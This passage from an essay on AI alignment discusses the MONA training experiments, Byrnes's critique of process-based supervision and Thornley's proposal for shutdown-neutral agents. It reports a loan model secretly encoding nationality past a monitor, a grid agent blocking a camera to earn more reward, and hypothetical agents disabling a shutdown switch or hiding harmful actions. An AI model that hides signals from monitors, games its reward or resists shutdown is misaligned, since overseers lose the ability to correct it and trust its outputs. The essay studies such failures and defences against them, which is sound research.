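The second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote the application without the nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than anybody could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the rewritten application. Given a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described her debts as very low for her income. For an English teacher with the same figures, it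 warned that she had very little money left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's decisions became much less accurate, but the MONA model's did not.

In the third experiment, an agent on a grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end when a camera saw the first box go in. An honest solution that took 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes might take 20 steps and earn 1.80. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

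The overseer must not base approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the loan model finish each application and used the outcome as approval. The model being trained then learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy, and the cheating returned.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. And it gives up strategies that people can't appreciate in advance, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

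An agent trained with MONA still maximises something, so calling it a utility maximiser does not distinguish it from an agent that blocks cameras. Farquhar and colleagues use the same mathematics to distinguish them, proving that an ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and its current reward and approval. The MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the step it is proposing.

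### Whether an overseer can judge each step

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes accepts that the method solves the narrow problem it addresses. If training never rewards an action for its effects in the world, it can't gradually teach an AI to grab power unnoticed. But he doubts that the resulting AI would be useful and thinks a harder problem remains.

His first doubt is whether the overseer would have enough context to reward the AI properly. An AI that is months into designing an aeroplane might propose emailing a supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its bolts. This may be exactly the right question, but the overseer has to recognise that it is better than a thousand similar emails that would achieve nothing, and the AI has no interest of its own in finding the useful one. An overseer who knew enough to do this would have had to repeat much of the project.

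Requests for information are especially hard to judge. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and wants to buy the official standard for $225. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is really unsure or has learned that such requests earn approval. At best, the AI will ask for things the overseer would think it might need, which is a bad way to fill the gaps in its knowledge.

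Farquhar and colleagues have partial answers. The AI can explain its reasons before the overseer decides, though this increases the incentive to give misleading explanations. Overseers can put a lot of effort into approval during training, even whole research projects. Approval can also be rough. When the researchers added random errors to it in the grid experiment, agents that planned a few steps ahead still did the task without blocking the camera. But the grid was tiny, and the two tasks for language models had only two steps each. None of these experiments tested the case that worries Byrnes, a project so long that the overseer loses track.

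The harder problem is that an AI may acquire goals its designers never intended. Predicting an action's consequences helps an AI predict whether an overseer will approve of it. The AI could come to care about those consequences, and training would not discourage this as long as caring about them also earned approval. Pursuing them might conflict with earning approval only when the AI saw a chance to escape, and by then it would be too late to correct the AI. Byrnes bases this argument on the kind of AI he expects, which learns mainly by reinforcement and plans with an explicit model of the world. He warns that the argument may not apply to language models.

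### Agents that do not mind how long they run

Thornley, who argues that agents can avoid bad trades without complete preferences, proposes using incomplete preferences to make agents safe. An agent with complete preferences is very unlikely to be neutral about shutdown. Even if it considers a short run and a long run equally good, making the long run slightly better gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and making the long run slightly worse gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long run with more paperclips to a long run with fewer, but has no preference between any long run and any short one.

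Together with some other simple conditions, this makes the agent act as though it were certain that it could not change its chance of shutdown at any moment. Here is an example with an early and a late shutdown:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Spend time disabling the switch | 3 | 9 | 10% |

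An ordinary maximiser expects 7 paperclips from working and 8.4 from disabling the shutdown switch, so it disables the switch. Thornley's agent treats the chance of early shutdown as 50% whether or not it disables the switch. It expects 7 paperclips from working and 6 from disabling the switch, so it works. Nobody wanted the agent to care about paperclips, but it still leaves the switch alone. The proposal is meant to protect people when the rest of the agent's training has gone wrong.

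Thornley trains an agent to have no preference between run lengths by rewarding it for choosing between them at random. In a simplified version, the agent does two runs and receives a reward of 1 for each, but only 0.5 for the second if it is the same length as the first. An agent that always picks the long run gets 1.5. One that tosses a coin gets 1.75 on average, the most it can get without knowing its first choice. If it remembered that choice, it could alternate and get 2 without any randomness, so the training has to hide it. The method worked when Thornley and colleagues tried it on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

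Critics asked what would stop the agent from building a second machine that resists shutdown, or from sending a drone to remove somebody who stands where it wants a paperclip factory. Thornley replies that copies of the agent would inherit its neutrality, and that making a different kind of machine would take a separate training process, which people could watch for. The agent might still use the drone, but it would have little reason to use extra resources to hide it, so people could notice and shut the agent down. This safeguard fails if the drone does its damage before anybody can shut the agent down. It also assumes that secrecy has no advantage besides avoiding shutdown. If people would destroy the drone but leave the agent running, hiding the drone could produce more paperclips in runs of the same length, and the agent would then prefer to hide it.

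Neutrality also has a drawback. If an accident that destroys the robot counts as a shutdown, the robot won't give up anything to make such accidents less likely.

### Where the framing helps

Thornley's proposal is a good example of how decision theory can help a designer. The theorems show that completeness is one of the conditions that make neutrality about shutdown so fragile, so a designer can try to train an agent with incomplete preferences. An informal description of an AI that "doesn't mind" being off would not have suggested which condition to relax or what to check for afterwards.

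Separating the planner from the reward makes other failures easier to define. Mindermann and Armstrong use it to describe manipulation, saying that a machine may be manipulating people when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward badly. For example, an app might offer Dana loans only late at night, when she is tired. Applying the definition requires knowing something about Dana's reward and her planner, but it explains what is wrong with the app even if she accepts every loan.

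How much the rational-agent framing helps with learning what people want depends on the task. A designer of self-driving cars can give a fairly short list of what makes a good journey and of the mistakes drivers commonly make. The reward function then describes a smaller problem than "drive as people would want", and the designer can use data to solve much of what remains. For governing a city, the list of mistakes would include most of what the citizens disagree about, so specifying a good mayor's utility function would require settling the same arguments as specifying what a good mayor would do.
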